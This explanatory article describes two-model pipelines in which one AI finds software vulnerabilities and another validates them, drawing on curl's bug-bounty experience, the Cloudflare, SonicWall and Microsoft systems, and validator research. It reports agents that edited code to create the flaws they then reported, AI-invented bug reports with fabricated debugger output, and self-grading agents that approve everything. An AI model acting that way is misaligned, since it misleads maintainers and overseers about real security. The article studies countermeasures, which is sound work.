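# Using one AI model to find problems and a different one to check them

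## What a discovery model and a validation model do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text and code to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run commands and look at the results before taking the next step. Companies and researchers use agents to search large bodies of material for problems, most often security flaws in source code. Agents find real flaws, but they also report flaws that do not exist, in the same confident detail.

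Some pipelines divide the work of finding and checking problems between two models. The discovery model searches for problems and reports them. An unchecked report is called a candidate. The validation model, or validator, accepts or rejects each candidate, and only accepted candidates go on to a person. Ordinary software, called a harness, gives the models their tasks, stores the results and passes findings from stage to stage.

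The validator may be a fresh instance of the discovery model, a closely related model, or a model from another family. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture or training lineage, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a working system in which one model finds flaws in the company's code and a completely different model checks them.

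One bad report illustrates the two jobs. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he examined a report that an AI system had written about curl. The report named a faulty function (a named block of code) and described a crash. As proof, it included a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, including the contents of the processor's registers. The function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the AI had invented the debugger session and the register values.

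In a two-model pipeline, this report would be a candidate for the validator to check. A validator with access to curl's source code could search for the function, find nothing and reject the report. With only the report's text, it would have much less evidence to judge by, since an invented report can be internally consistent.

### Why checking became the bottleneck

Finding a security flaw used to take about as much effort as assessing the report. In April 2019, curl began running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software projects. Reports to the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In September 2025, three or four reports arrived each week, and seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually occupied several of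 the seven, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

Somewhat more than 15% of submissions to the curl bug bounty were real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but the share dropped below 5% from the start of 2025, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). At three or four reports a week, that is at most one real vulnerability every five weeks. The program ended on January 31, 2026.

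Language models were only part of the cause. Stenberg also blamed worse reports from humans and a growing readiness to look for flaws in curl without helping to improve it. He suspected that the reward money attracted much of the trouble. According to HackerOne's figures, report volumes at comparable projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails were flat or slightly down over the same year, so the ease of producing reports with language models cannot by itself explain why curl fared so much worse.

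Two months later HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded program that had paid for flaws in open-source software since 2013. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a paper on a pipeline of agents for finding defects, attributes the pause to submissions overwhelming the capacity for triage, the work of sorting real reports from wrong ones. In its notice, effective March 27, HackerOne (2026) instead said that AI-assisted research had expanded discovery and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The program's rules fit HackerOne's account better. The program paid only for vulnerabilities that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and published, so maintainers should have rejected an invented flaw long before anyone claimed a reward. The Node.js project, whose rewards came from the same fund, then paused its own bounty (*Security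 Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

Projects can run short of time to sort reports or time to fix the problems they describe, and a validator directly relieves only the first shortage. curl has recently had both. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, 2026, without rewards, and that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with the confirmed share back at 15 to 16%. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

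The workload still grew. Stenberg says good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and each still takes hours to days. According to the weekly letter of October 24, 2026, about ten reports arrived per day during one stretch of October, and Stenberg spent most of a week on them. The project then decided to handle all reports of low or medium severity in public so outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the key maintainers as overloaded and the change as a matter of survival.

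Wrong reports are still the main complaint elsewhere. Google suspended its bug bounty for open-source software on October 1, 2026, because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as the company put it (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from September 17 to October 6 because a surge of AI-generated reports was burning out its volunteers.

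### The four outcomes of a check

The validator can accept a real candidate, reject a real one, accept a wrong one or reject a wrong one. Counting these four outcomes requires a definition of "real", and the choice of definition matters a great deal in security work.

On November 5, 2026, curl received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that have signed up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the maintainers' initial verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs with no significant security consequence, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it described. The share of candidates that were real was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities, or 91% counting any genuine fault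 in the code. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for the lowest severity level, so the 11% would have been higher under their earlier standard.

The table shows the results when a hypothetical validator checks 100 candidates, accepting 80% of the real ones and 20% of the wrong ones. In this example, 15 of the candidates are real, which is close to the share of reports that curl was confirming in spring 2026.

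| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real candidates | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong candidates | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are real before any checking, here 15%. The true acceptance rate is the share of real candidates that the validator accepts, 12 of 15, or 80%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 17 of 85, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are real, 12 of 29, or about 41%. The validator helps the maintainers a lot, because they read 29 reports instead of 100 and a much larger share of them are real. However, nobody looks at the three real flaws that the validator rejected.

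Recall is the share of all real problems that the whole pipeline finds and keeps. It can't be calculated from the table alone, because the discovery model will have missed some flaws. If the code contained 30 real flaws, the discovery model found 15 of them and the validator kept 12, so recall would be 12 of 30, or 40%. Outside a test with known flaws, nobody knows the total number of real flaws, which is why Cloudflare declines to state a recall for its system.

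Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the validator. Writing b for the base rate, t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate:

precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

At a base rate of 5%, the upper bound on curl's confirmed share in 2025, the same validator would have a precision of about 17%. At 91%, the share of OSS-Scanner's candidates that described some genuine fault, its precision would be about 98%. A developer could quote either figure for a validator with the same error rates. In practice the error rates would probably change too, because deciding whether something is a vulnerability looks harder than deciding whether it is a fault. Stenberg finds that AI systems are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters are too.

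### Self-review, voting and debate

Several other techniques also use multiple rounds of model output on the same problem, but experimental results for them may not hold for a separate validator.

In self-review, a model reads its own answer and criticises or revises it. Agarwal names Reflexion and Self-Refine as the methods that established the practice. The model reviews the answer with the same training it had when it wrote it, and often with its earlier reasoning still in context. Starting the review in a fresh context removes that reasoning but doesn't change the training. Cloudflare warns that a discovery agent that grades its own work will confidently approve all of it, and does not let its validator file findings of its own.

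In a voting panel, several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question, and the harness takes the most common answer. A validator has the narrower task of looking for a reason why a specific claim is wrong, and one good reason is enough to reject the claim. In the first checking stage of Agarwal's pipeline, a single refutation supported by the code removes a candidate, whereas on a panel the majority could outvote the one member that found the problem.

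In debate, two models argue opposite sides and respond to each other before a judge, who may be a person or a model. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. According to Agarwal's summary of later research, debate has improved factual accuracy and helped judges without expertise, but simple versions have also made answers less accurate. By contrast, a validator of the kind in the table gives a final verdict, so the discovery model has no chance to reply with a fluent argument that could change the outcome.

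Working systems mix these forms. Agarwal's pipeline runs some agents that argue for a candidate and others that argue against it, all from one model family, and adds a critic from another family only at the end. When such a system performs well, the overall result doesn't show whether that is due to the fresh contexts, the instruction to refute, the number of reviewers or the change of family.

### When a second model adds evidence

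A validator's acceptance is evidence that a candidate is real if the validator accepts real candidates more often than wrong ones. The ratio of the two acceptance rates measures how strong that evidence is. In the table, the validator accepts 80% of real candidates and 20% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by 4. The odds rise from 15:85 before the check to 60:85 after it, which is the same as the 12:17 in the first column.

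Now suppose that the validator also accepts 80% of the wrong candidates. It passes 12 real ones and 68 wrong ones, so 15% of what it passes is real, the same share as before the check. It removes 20 candidates, but people may trust the remaining 80 more than before because two models have agreed on each. For the 68 wrong ones, this is false agreement, meaning that both models have accepted the same false claim.

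The false acceptance rate that matters is how often the validator accepts the discovery model's own mistakes. A validator might reject nearly every wrong claim in a general test and still do badly in the pipeline, because the wrong claims it receives there are ones the discovery model has already judged correct. For example, a discovery model might report a memory error in a function because it overlooked a check elsewhere in the program that stops dangerous input from reaching that function. A validator that reads the calling code will reject the report, but one that also assumes dangerous input can reach the function will accept it, however careful the rest of its reasoning.

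A validator from another model family might make different mistakes because it was trained differently. Cloudflare describes its second model as "an unbiased, adversarial third party". Different training makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. Models from different companies can have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same items more often than their error rates would predict if their errors were independent. Finding out when a second model adds evidence and when it repeats the first model's error requires candidates independently known to be true or false. It also requires a comparison with running the first model again in a fresh context, which is cheaper.

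## The path of one finding through a two-model pipeline

Cloudflare's pipeline has two systems. The Vulnerability Discovery Harness searches repositories, each holding one project's source code, and reports candidate vulnerabilities. The Vulnerability Validation System collects these reports and those from other automated sources, then turns them into repair work for engineering teams. In June 2026, Cloudflare said that each system ran on a different model but did not name the models.

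The pipeline began as about 450 lines of written instructions for auditing one repository in a single session. One run found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found together. After about an hour, the session also filled the model's context, the text it can work with at one time, and the model lost track of its earlier findings. Cloudflare then gave each phase of the instructions to a separate agent and stored all the results in a database, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Each agent now has a narrow job and uses less than a quarter of its context.

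| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery harness** | | | |
| Mapping | Source code of one repository | Architecture document and a queue of hunting tasks | Model |
| Hunting | One attack class and one area of the code | Candidates, each with a threat model, a test and a patch | Model, with tools for running code |
| Mechanical check | Candidate | Candidate whose citations exist and whose test and patch parse | Plain code |
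| Attempt at disproof | Candidate that passed the mechanical check | Accepted finding, rejection, or request for a person to reproduce it | Model |
| Deduplication | Findings from this harness | One record for each underlying fault | Plain code and model |
| Tracing | Finding in code that other projects use | New hunting tasks in those projects | Model, with an index of the code |
| **Validation system** | | | |
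| Deduplication | Findings from all sources, and existing tickets | One record for each bug | Plain code, then model |
| Judgement | Finding, and information about live services | Priority and responsible team | Model |
| Fixing | Finding with its patch and test | Tested change for a person to review | Model and plain code |

### Inside the discovery harness

Suppose a library shared by several of Cloudflare's services contains a function that can read past the end of a message. This hypothetical flaw would pass through the stages of Cloudflare's actual pipeline.

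Three agents first read the library's repository in parallel and write a document that covers how to build the software, where outside data enters it and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. They also decide which attack classes, or kinds of flaw, to look for. The harness supplies about ten, including memory corruption, and the agents can invent others to suit the repository. Each hunting task pairs one attack class with one part of the code. About fifty hunting agents typically work at once, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a post Cloudflare published a month earlier about testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on its own code.

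One of these agents, looking for memory corruption in the message-handling code, finds the faulty function. It can compile a fragment of the library and run it in a sandbox, isolated from other systems. Before it can report anything, it must state a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw would let them cross. This rules out empty claims, such as a warning that someone with write access to a database can write to it. The report must also include a proposed patch and a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unmodified code.

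An agent that notices something suspicious outside its task starts a sibling task instead of investigating it itself. If an agent lacks a tool, such as a particular operating system to test on, it adds a request to a wishlist. A person can supply the tool, and the harness then repeats the task. Agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times by June.

Plain code checks the candidate first, confirming that the files and paths in the report exist and that the test and patch have valid syntax. Cloudflare's outline of the harness also lists line numbers and functions among the details to check mechanically. Such a check would have rejected the curl report about a nonexistent function without a model having to evaluate its argument.

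An isolated agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove the candidate. It may find that the attacker in the threat model could not exist, that the flaw can't be reached, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. For the library flaw, it might find that every caller checks the message length first. Some candidates look plausible but remain unproven, and Cloudflare sets those aside for a person to reproduce. This third result, besides acceptance and rejection, affects any error rates calculated from the stage's output.

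If the candidate survives, the harness looks for other reports of the same fault. A second hunting agent may have described the faulty function under a different attack class. If so, agents and plain code merge the two reports into one record.

A tracing agent then examines the projects that use the library, using an index of function names across repositories and a map of their dependencies. If outside input can reach the faulty function through one of those projects, the agent creates new hunting tasks there. One finding can therefore produce several more candidates, each of which goes through the same checks. In May Cloudflare called tracing the stage that matters most, because it determines whether a flaw is a vulnerability that an attacker can reach. Finally, a script writes up the result for human readers without using a model.

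The harness also uses rejected candidates to rewrite the instructions for hunting tasks still in the queue. This may help hunters make fewer mistakes, but they could also become better at writing candidates that this particular checking agent accepts. Either change would lower the rejection rate, so a falling rate is not enough to show that hunters are making fewer mistakes.

### Inside the validation system

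The library finding now joins a pool shared by all of Cloudflare's sources. The pool held 13,841 findings in June, which makes about 96 million pairs, far too many for a model to compare. Plain code indexes the findings by the files and functions they mention, the trust boundaries they involve and any rare words they contain. It uses the index to list a few possible matches for each finding, and an agent decides whether a single fix would close several of them. The stage also looks for existing tickets. If a later scan finds the same flaw, the system reopens the old record.

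In the judgement stage, Cloudflare determines whether the flaw matters in its live services. One agent searches the company's wiki, tickets, code history and configuration to learn how the affected service runs. It checks whether the flaw still exists in the latest version of the code and whether an attacker could reach it in production, and identifies the team responsible. The library flaw might be real but pose no immediate danger, for example because the only service that passed outside messages to the function has shut down. Cloudflare separates such latent flaws from ones that an attacker could exploit now, and from findings attributed to the wrong component.

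Another agent adapts the proposed patch and test to the repository's style. The test must fail before the patch and pass after it. If the test still fails, or if the change breaks other tests, the system blocks the change and alerts a person. A person must also review any change that passes before it is merged. Cloudflare had reason to require this, since some earlier model-written patches had fixed the original bug but quietly broken something else.

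### Which model tries to disprove the finding

Despite the systems' names, the first attempt to disprove a finding appears to come from the discovery model, not the second model, working in a fresh context with different instructions. In its June description, Cloudflare lists the disproving agent among the stages of the discovery harness, which runs on one model, and counts candidates as having survived validation before they enter the validation system.

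The May post is unclear about whether the reviewing agent used a different model. Its main text says that the agent had "a different prompt, a different model", but its list of stages mentions only the different prompt. Cloudflare may have changed the arrangement between the May and June posts, or the main text may have been referring to the later review, and the June post doesn't make clear which.

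The distinction affects how much credit the second model deserves. The disproving agent checks whether a candidate is true. The judgement agent rechecks the source code, but it mostly assesses whether a flaw is reachable in production and who should fix it. If the discovery model misreads a piece of code and then misreads it again in a fresh context, the false candidate reaches a different model whose job is broader than refuting it. The discovery harness reduced 20,799 raw candidates to about 12,057 before this stage, and if the June description is right, the second model had no part in that reduction.

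Cloudflare justifies the second model by saying that it judges findings with "an entirely different set of logical weights and training data". The weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training, certainly differ between the two models. Cloudflare also calls the second model "unbiased", but that claim still needs testing. The company does not report how often the second model catches a false finding that the first has accepted. In its May post, Cloudflare also says that models in general have a bias towards reporting bugs when asked to find them, whether or not the code contains any. A second model with that bias could also tend to accept the reports it receives.

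### Several model families at SonicWall

SonicWall, a network security company, changes model families more often. Madugula's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes a nine-stage pipeline that the company has used on a large C codebase since mid-2025.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reads one source file at a time and writes a structured report on each suspected flaw. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model compares the report with the source code and checks for exaggerated or invented claims. A model then extracts the suspect function's name, and a tool based on a compiler (software that turns source code into a runnable program) retrieves that function and all the definitions it depends on. OpenAI's o1 reassesses the report using this fuller text. Next, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, searches the whole repository and traces the function's callers. If the final verdict is that the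 flaw is valid, with high confidence and sufficient severity, the pipeline opens a ticket for the developers.

Madugula traces one finding through these stages in a constructed example. A function replaces special characters with codes up to seven characters long and writes the result to a buffer, a reserved area of memory, without checking that it fits. Claude Sonnet reports the function as vulnerable, and DeepSeek R1 and o1 agree. Claude Code then finds all 11 places where the program calls the function. Each reserves nine times the length of the original text, which is more than enough, so the pipeline rejects the finding with a stated confidence of 0.95.

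Models from three families agree on a false claim in this example because none of them has access to the callers. The agent that corrects the mistake belongs to the same family as the model that first made it. It succeeds because it has access to the rest of the code, after two changes of family had failed to catch the mistake. The example is constructed, so it can't show how often this happens, and Madugula says that most findings take a less dramatic route.

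Madugula is more cautious than Cloudflare about what using different models adds. Different models share some biases, such as a tendency to flag well-known risky operations when the surrounding code is missing, and checking one model with another doesn't remove a bias they share. Madugula expects the benefit to come from catching made-up findings, because two model families are unlikely to invent the same nonexistent code path. SonicWall has not run controlled experiments on this. Madugula's strongest evidence is that developers keep taking work from the pipeline's queue, which they would have stopped doing if it were mostly noise. That is reasonable evidence that the pipeline as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from changing model families rather than from the extraction tool or the search for callers. The team credits the extraction tool with the biggest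 improvement in its analysis, but this too is based on observation, not a controlled comparison.

The two companies also divide the repair work differently. SonicWall's developers write the patches, and an agent that cannot edit files checks whether each patch fixes the reported flaw. At Cloudflare, agents write the patches and people review them.

### Roles by cost at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that the company uses on its own code, including Windows. Its stages are similar to Cloudflare's. Agents prepare the code, scan it, validate the possible flaws, merge duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows, run the program to prove that the flaw exists. During validation, some agents argue that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, and others argue that the attacker could not.

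Microsoft assigns models to roles partly by cost. One leading model does the hardest reasoning. Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, handle many debates cheaply. A second leading model serves as what Microsoft calls an independent counterpoint. Microsoft doesn't say which models these are, or whether the two leading ones come from different developers.

When one agent reports a flaw and the opposing agent cannot refute it, Microsoft treats the finding as more credible. But if the opposing agent is a small model, it might fail to refute a false finding because the code is too difficult for it. If it was distilled from the larger model that reports the flaws, it might also have learned that model's mistakes, which would make the debate less independent than it looks.

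The mix of models in MDASH has since changed. According to the product page *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, Microsoft's model of that name handles up to 90% of the system's tasks, leaving the largest models for exceptionally hard ones. The page doesn't separate finding tasks from checking tasks. If the same model does both for most candidates, a different model checks only the rest.

### Independence from a single supplier

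Cloudflare also uses two models because it wants to treat suppliers as interchangeable. A supplier can withdraw a model, or change how it behaves without releasing a new version, for example by adjusting how much computation goes into each answer.

Cloudflare wrote on June 18, 2026 that developers who had built tightly around one model had already seen it become unavailable. It didn't name the model, but there had been an obvious example six days earlier. On June 12, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic said it had to switch them off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration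 across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

An interruption like this is a better reason to be able to replace a model quickly than to run two at once. A pipeline that needs one supplier for discovery and another for validation will stall when either is unavailable, unless it has a replacement ready. The remaining model could do both jobs, but the pipeline would then lose the cross-check between models while its operators were busy keeping it running.

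Replacing a model takes little technical effort in these designs. Madugula says SonicWall can do it by editing one line of configuration, and Microsoft says a single setting is enough to test a new model against the current ones. Checking whether the pipeline still works as well takes longer. At SonicWall, a newer version of Claude Sonnet changed the noise in the first stage's reports, and Madugula warns that every replacement needs validation. A new discovery model may also make different mistakes, which can change the share of findings that an unchanged validator accepts.

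Cloudflare has since launched a service that searches customers' code using one supplier's models. The service grew out of the internal harness. Early access began on September 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026). Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the service uses OpenAI models for mapping the code, hunting and validation, with GPT-5.6 Cyber used in all three. They don't explain why they left out a second supplier, and they don't say that the internal pipeline has changed. Software outside the model checks each proposed patch or firewall rule. Cloudflare's staff provide the independent check on the model's findings, validating the output before the customer decides what to do with it.

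## How a validator is made to oppose a finding

Language models often say a finding is correct when asked, even if it is wrong. Developers try to counter this in three ways, often combined: telling the validator to refute the finding, hiding the discovery model's argument from the validator, and running the validator on a different model from the one that made the finding.

### Why validators agree by default

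*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models accept each other's mistakes. Fourteen models commented on what was wrong with each of 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled every comment from six of the models, so the researchers could check the judgements of those comments.

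Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones too. If a validator accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a comment is valid by only about 1.3. If 15% of the candidates it checked were real, about 18% of the ones it accepted would be real.

Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Ordinary accuracy scores hide it when most of the material is correct. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a model that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any model, but it also accepted the lowest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

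Training may be part of the cause. Developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites earlier research in which models trained this way tended to agree rather than challenge. The task may also have encouraged agreement, because the validators' instructions presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work and included the assistant's corrected program. The instructions did warn that the comments might be invalid.

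A majority vote doesn't help much when most of the models share a bias. In this experiment, a majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues proposed a minority veto instead, in which the system rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 models judge it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It also handled missing answers better. Nearly 10% of the judgements were unusable, and under the majority rule each one effectively counted against the comment.

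Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on what share of the findings are invalid. Among 1,000 comments with the same share of invalid ones as in the study, the veto would remove about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones. If 150 of 1,000 candidates were real, a veto with the same error rates would remove about 263 wrong candidates and 7 real ones.

The researchers chose four votes because that threshold gave the best estimates of how often each model's comments were valid. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in such an estimate, so a developer who wants a filter might need a different threshold. To find it, the developer would need candidates already known to be true or false. No threshold would have caught every invalid comment, because 26% of them got past all 14 models.

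Newer models can be much less lenient, at least on simple tasks. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models from six vendors review short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models passed 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

However, these models were judging code, while a validator judges a claim that code is faulty. A reviewer that is too strict about code finds faults that aren't there, so as a validator it could accept false findings. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, found such strictness. According to Farrag's summary, the twelve models tested rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A validator may therefore accept a false finding because it tends to agree or because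 it tends to find fault with code.

### Three ways to create opposition

| What changes | Ordinary check | Opposed check | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Assess whether the finding is correct | Look for a reason why the finding is wrong | Agreeing without searching for counter-evidence |
| Information | Read the discovery model's full argument | Read the claim and the code, without the argument | Repeating a faulty step because the argument made it look settled |
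| Weights | Use the same model | Use a model from another family | Repeating a mistake that comes from the first model's training |

Suppose a discovery model reports that a function can write past the end of a buffer because none of its callers limits the length of the input. A validator told to refute the report looks for a caller that does. If the discovery model's argument lists the callers but leaves one out, a validator that reads the list may check only those callers. Without the list, it has to find the callers itself. But if the discovery model misunderstands how the programming language converts one type of number to another, a fresh instance of that model may well make the same mistake. A model with different training is more likely to catch the error.

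### The instruction to refute

A more demanding instruction can make a model stricter without making it better at telling correct work from faulty work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether programs met their written requirements. When they also asked it to explain its verdict, the number of faulty programs it accepted on one benchmark fell from 19 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

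Farrag repeated the study and found a much smaller increase in wrong rejections. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs that the six newer models rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some of the difference from the original study came from incorrect labels. Under the original labels, the newer models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs, but many programs labelled correct were faulty. Neither study tested an instruction to refute, but they show why a developer should measure both acceptance rates after changing an instruction, since a validator that rejects more of everything will also reject more real flaws.

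Hostile wording may not be necessary either. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared six instructions for a critic model that helps another model clean data. The most aggressive was to "find errors and challenge every claim", while another described the critic as a collaborator. Every version tested on error detection improved the results. The collaborative one improved them most, raising F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 27.2 percentage points. Finding errors in data is a different task from disproving a report, so this doesn't settle how to word a validator's instructions.

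Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, provide evidence on where to put the instruction. They asked models to judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and supplied notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. They deliberately made some notes false, either by describing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or by describing an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

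When false assurances replaced accurate notes on the same code, the share of real vulnerabilities that a model caught fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for two models. In their answers, the models typically went to the code after an alarm and found the check, but they tended to repeat an assurance and move on, which may explain the difference.

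This result is encouraging for validators because a candidate is a kind of alarm. The danger may come one step later, if the pipeline passes a validator's reason for rejecting a candidate to another model. A reason such as "the caller already checks the length" is an assurance, and the second model may accept it without checking it, so a real flaw could be missed.

Liu and Gao then tried to make the models check the assurances. When they reworded each one as a claim to verify, one model identified 82% of the vulnerable functions, up from 64%. But they had picked this wording because it did best on those functions. On new functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance.

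Checking each note in a separate call worked better than adding a sentence to a larger task, though the evidence is strong for only one model. The main audit then received the confirmed notes and a list of those that the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance on unseen functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% for the same model. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

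When the first model had to verify claims one by one in the separate check, it refuted 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true claims. A validator that behaved this way would reject many real findings.

### Withholding the discovery model's argument

A report can influence its reader in ways unrelated to whether the flaw exists. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested how well eight language models rated the severity of flaws in 240 bug bounty reports, compared with ratings that vendors and reporters had already agreed on. The models' errors were systematic. The study notes that people who write such reports usually earn more for severe flaws and often describe what a flaw could lead to. A discovery model earns no reward, but its report can be persuasive in the same way. The experiment tested severity ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a validator will believe in a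 flaw that doesn't exist.

There is also some evidence that models are less likely to correct their own errors than someone else's. Song cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open-source models, on average, left 64.5% of errors uncorrected in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. A fresh context should help, because the reviewing instance has no record of having produced the work.

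Song tested fresh contexts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, which were Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each piece, and the model then reviewed the work under four conditions.

| Review condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
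| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The review in a new session, which was given nothing but the work, clearly beat just one alternative, the second review in the same session. Its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference).

The first version of Song's paper reported a significant lead over the single review, but Song later found that this lead came from one of the three runs. In another run, most of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded them. The fresh sessions also wrote their reviews in English while the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean, which could have affected the reviews and the automatic scoring.

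These results only weakly support withholding context. They also come from a broader task than validation, because the reviewer had to find unknown errors instead of judging one stated claim.

A validator can work without the discovery model's reasoning, but it needs the relevant code and an exact statement of the candidate finding. In SonicWall's constructed example, three models accepted a false finding because they did not have access to the function's callers.

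Another option is to show the supporting material later. Liu and Gao had the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes, then reconsider after reading them. Only this arrangement, of those they tested, made true notes measurably useful, but it did little against false assurances, and they tried it only on their development data. A pipeline could do the same by having the validator record a verdict on the claim alone before it reads the discovery model's argument for it.

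### Changing the weights

Song (2026) later added reviewers from other model families to the same experiment. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compares fresh reviews by Claude with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Claude, but the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

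The models found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, whereas two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two model families.

A validator from a different model family can also introduce new mistakes. A keyword search suggested that in 136 of the 1,995 wrong findings from the other models, the reviewer had called a feature or tool nonexistent because it lacked information about it. A validator that lacks information about a recently added function could likewise reject a real flaw in it.

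### Why a validator should not file findings

Cloudflare does not let a validator file its own findings, so it can only assess the candidate finding it is given. Cloudflare warns that agents will go to great lengths to produce a finding. Some edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had created.

Another of Song's experiments, reported in *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), suggests what might happen without the rule. Claude reviewed the same 30 pieces of work, asked questions about each, received answers from a separate session and then reviewed the work again. The first row of the table below gives the results for a single review, and the second gives the totals after both rounds.

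| Reviews | Planted errors found per piece | Wrong findings per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |

The second round found a few more real errors but added many more wrong findings. Song attributes this to pressure to report something new after the reviewer has already found the easier errors. In one example, one of the second round's seven new findings was genuine. Some reviewers also began criticising the answers to their questions instead of the work itself. In a pilot test, Song told them not to do this, but wrong findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because it counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as wrong, even if the finding was correct.

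A validator that can file findings has a similarly open-ended task. One that may only accept a candidate, reject it, or send it to a person can finish without reporting anything new. Barring the validator from filing findings also prevents its own findings from reaching people without an opposing check. The experimental support is indirect, because Song studied reviewers rather than validators, and neither Song nor Cloudflare compared a validator's performance with and without this restriction.

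The rule has a drawback, since a validator reading code closely may notice a real flaw. A harness could send the observation back to the discovery stage as a new task, where it would become a candidate and go through the usual checks.

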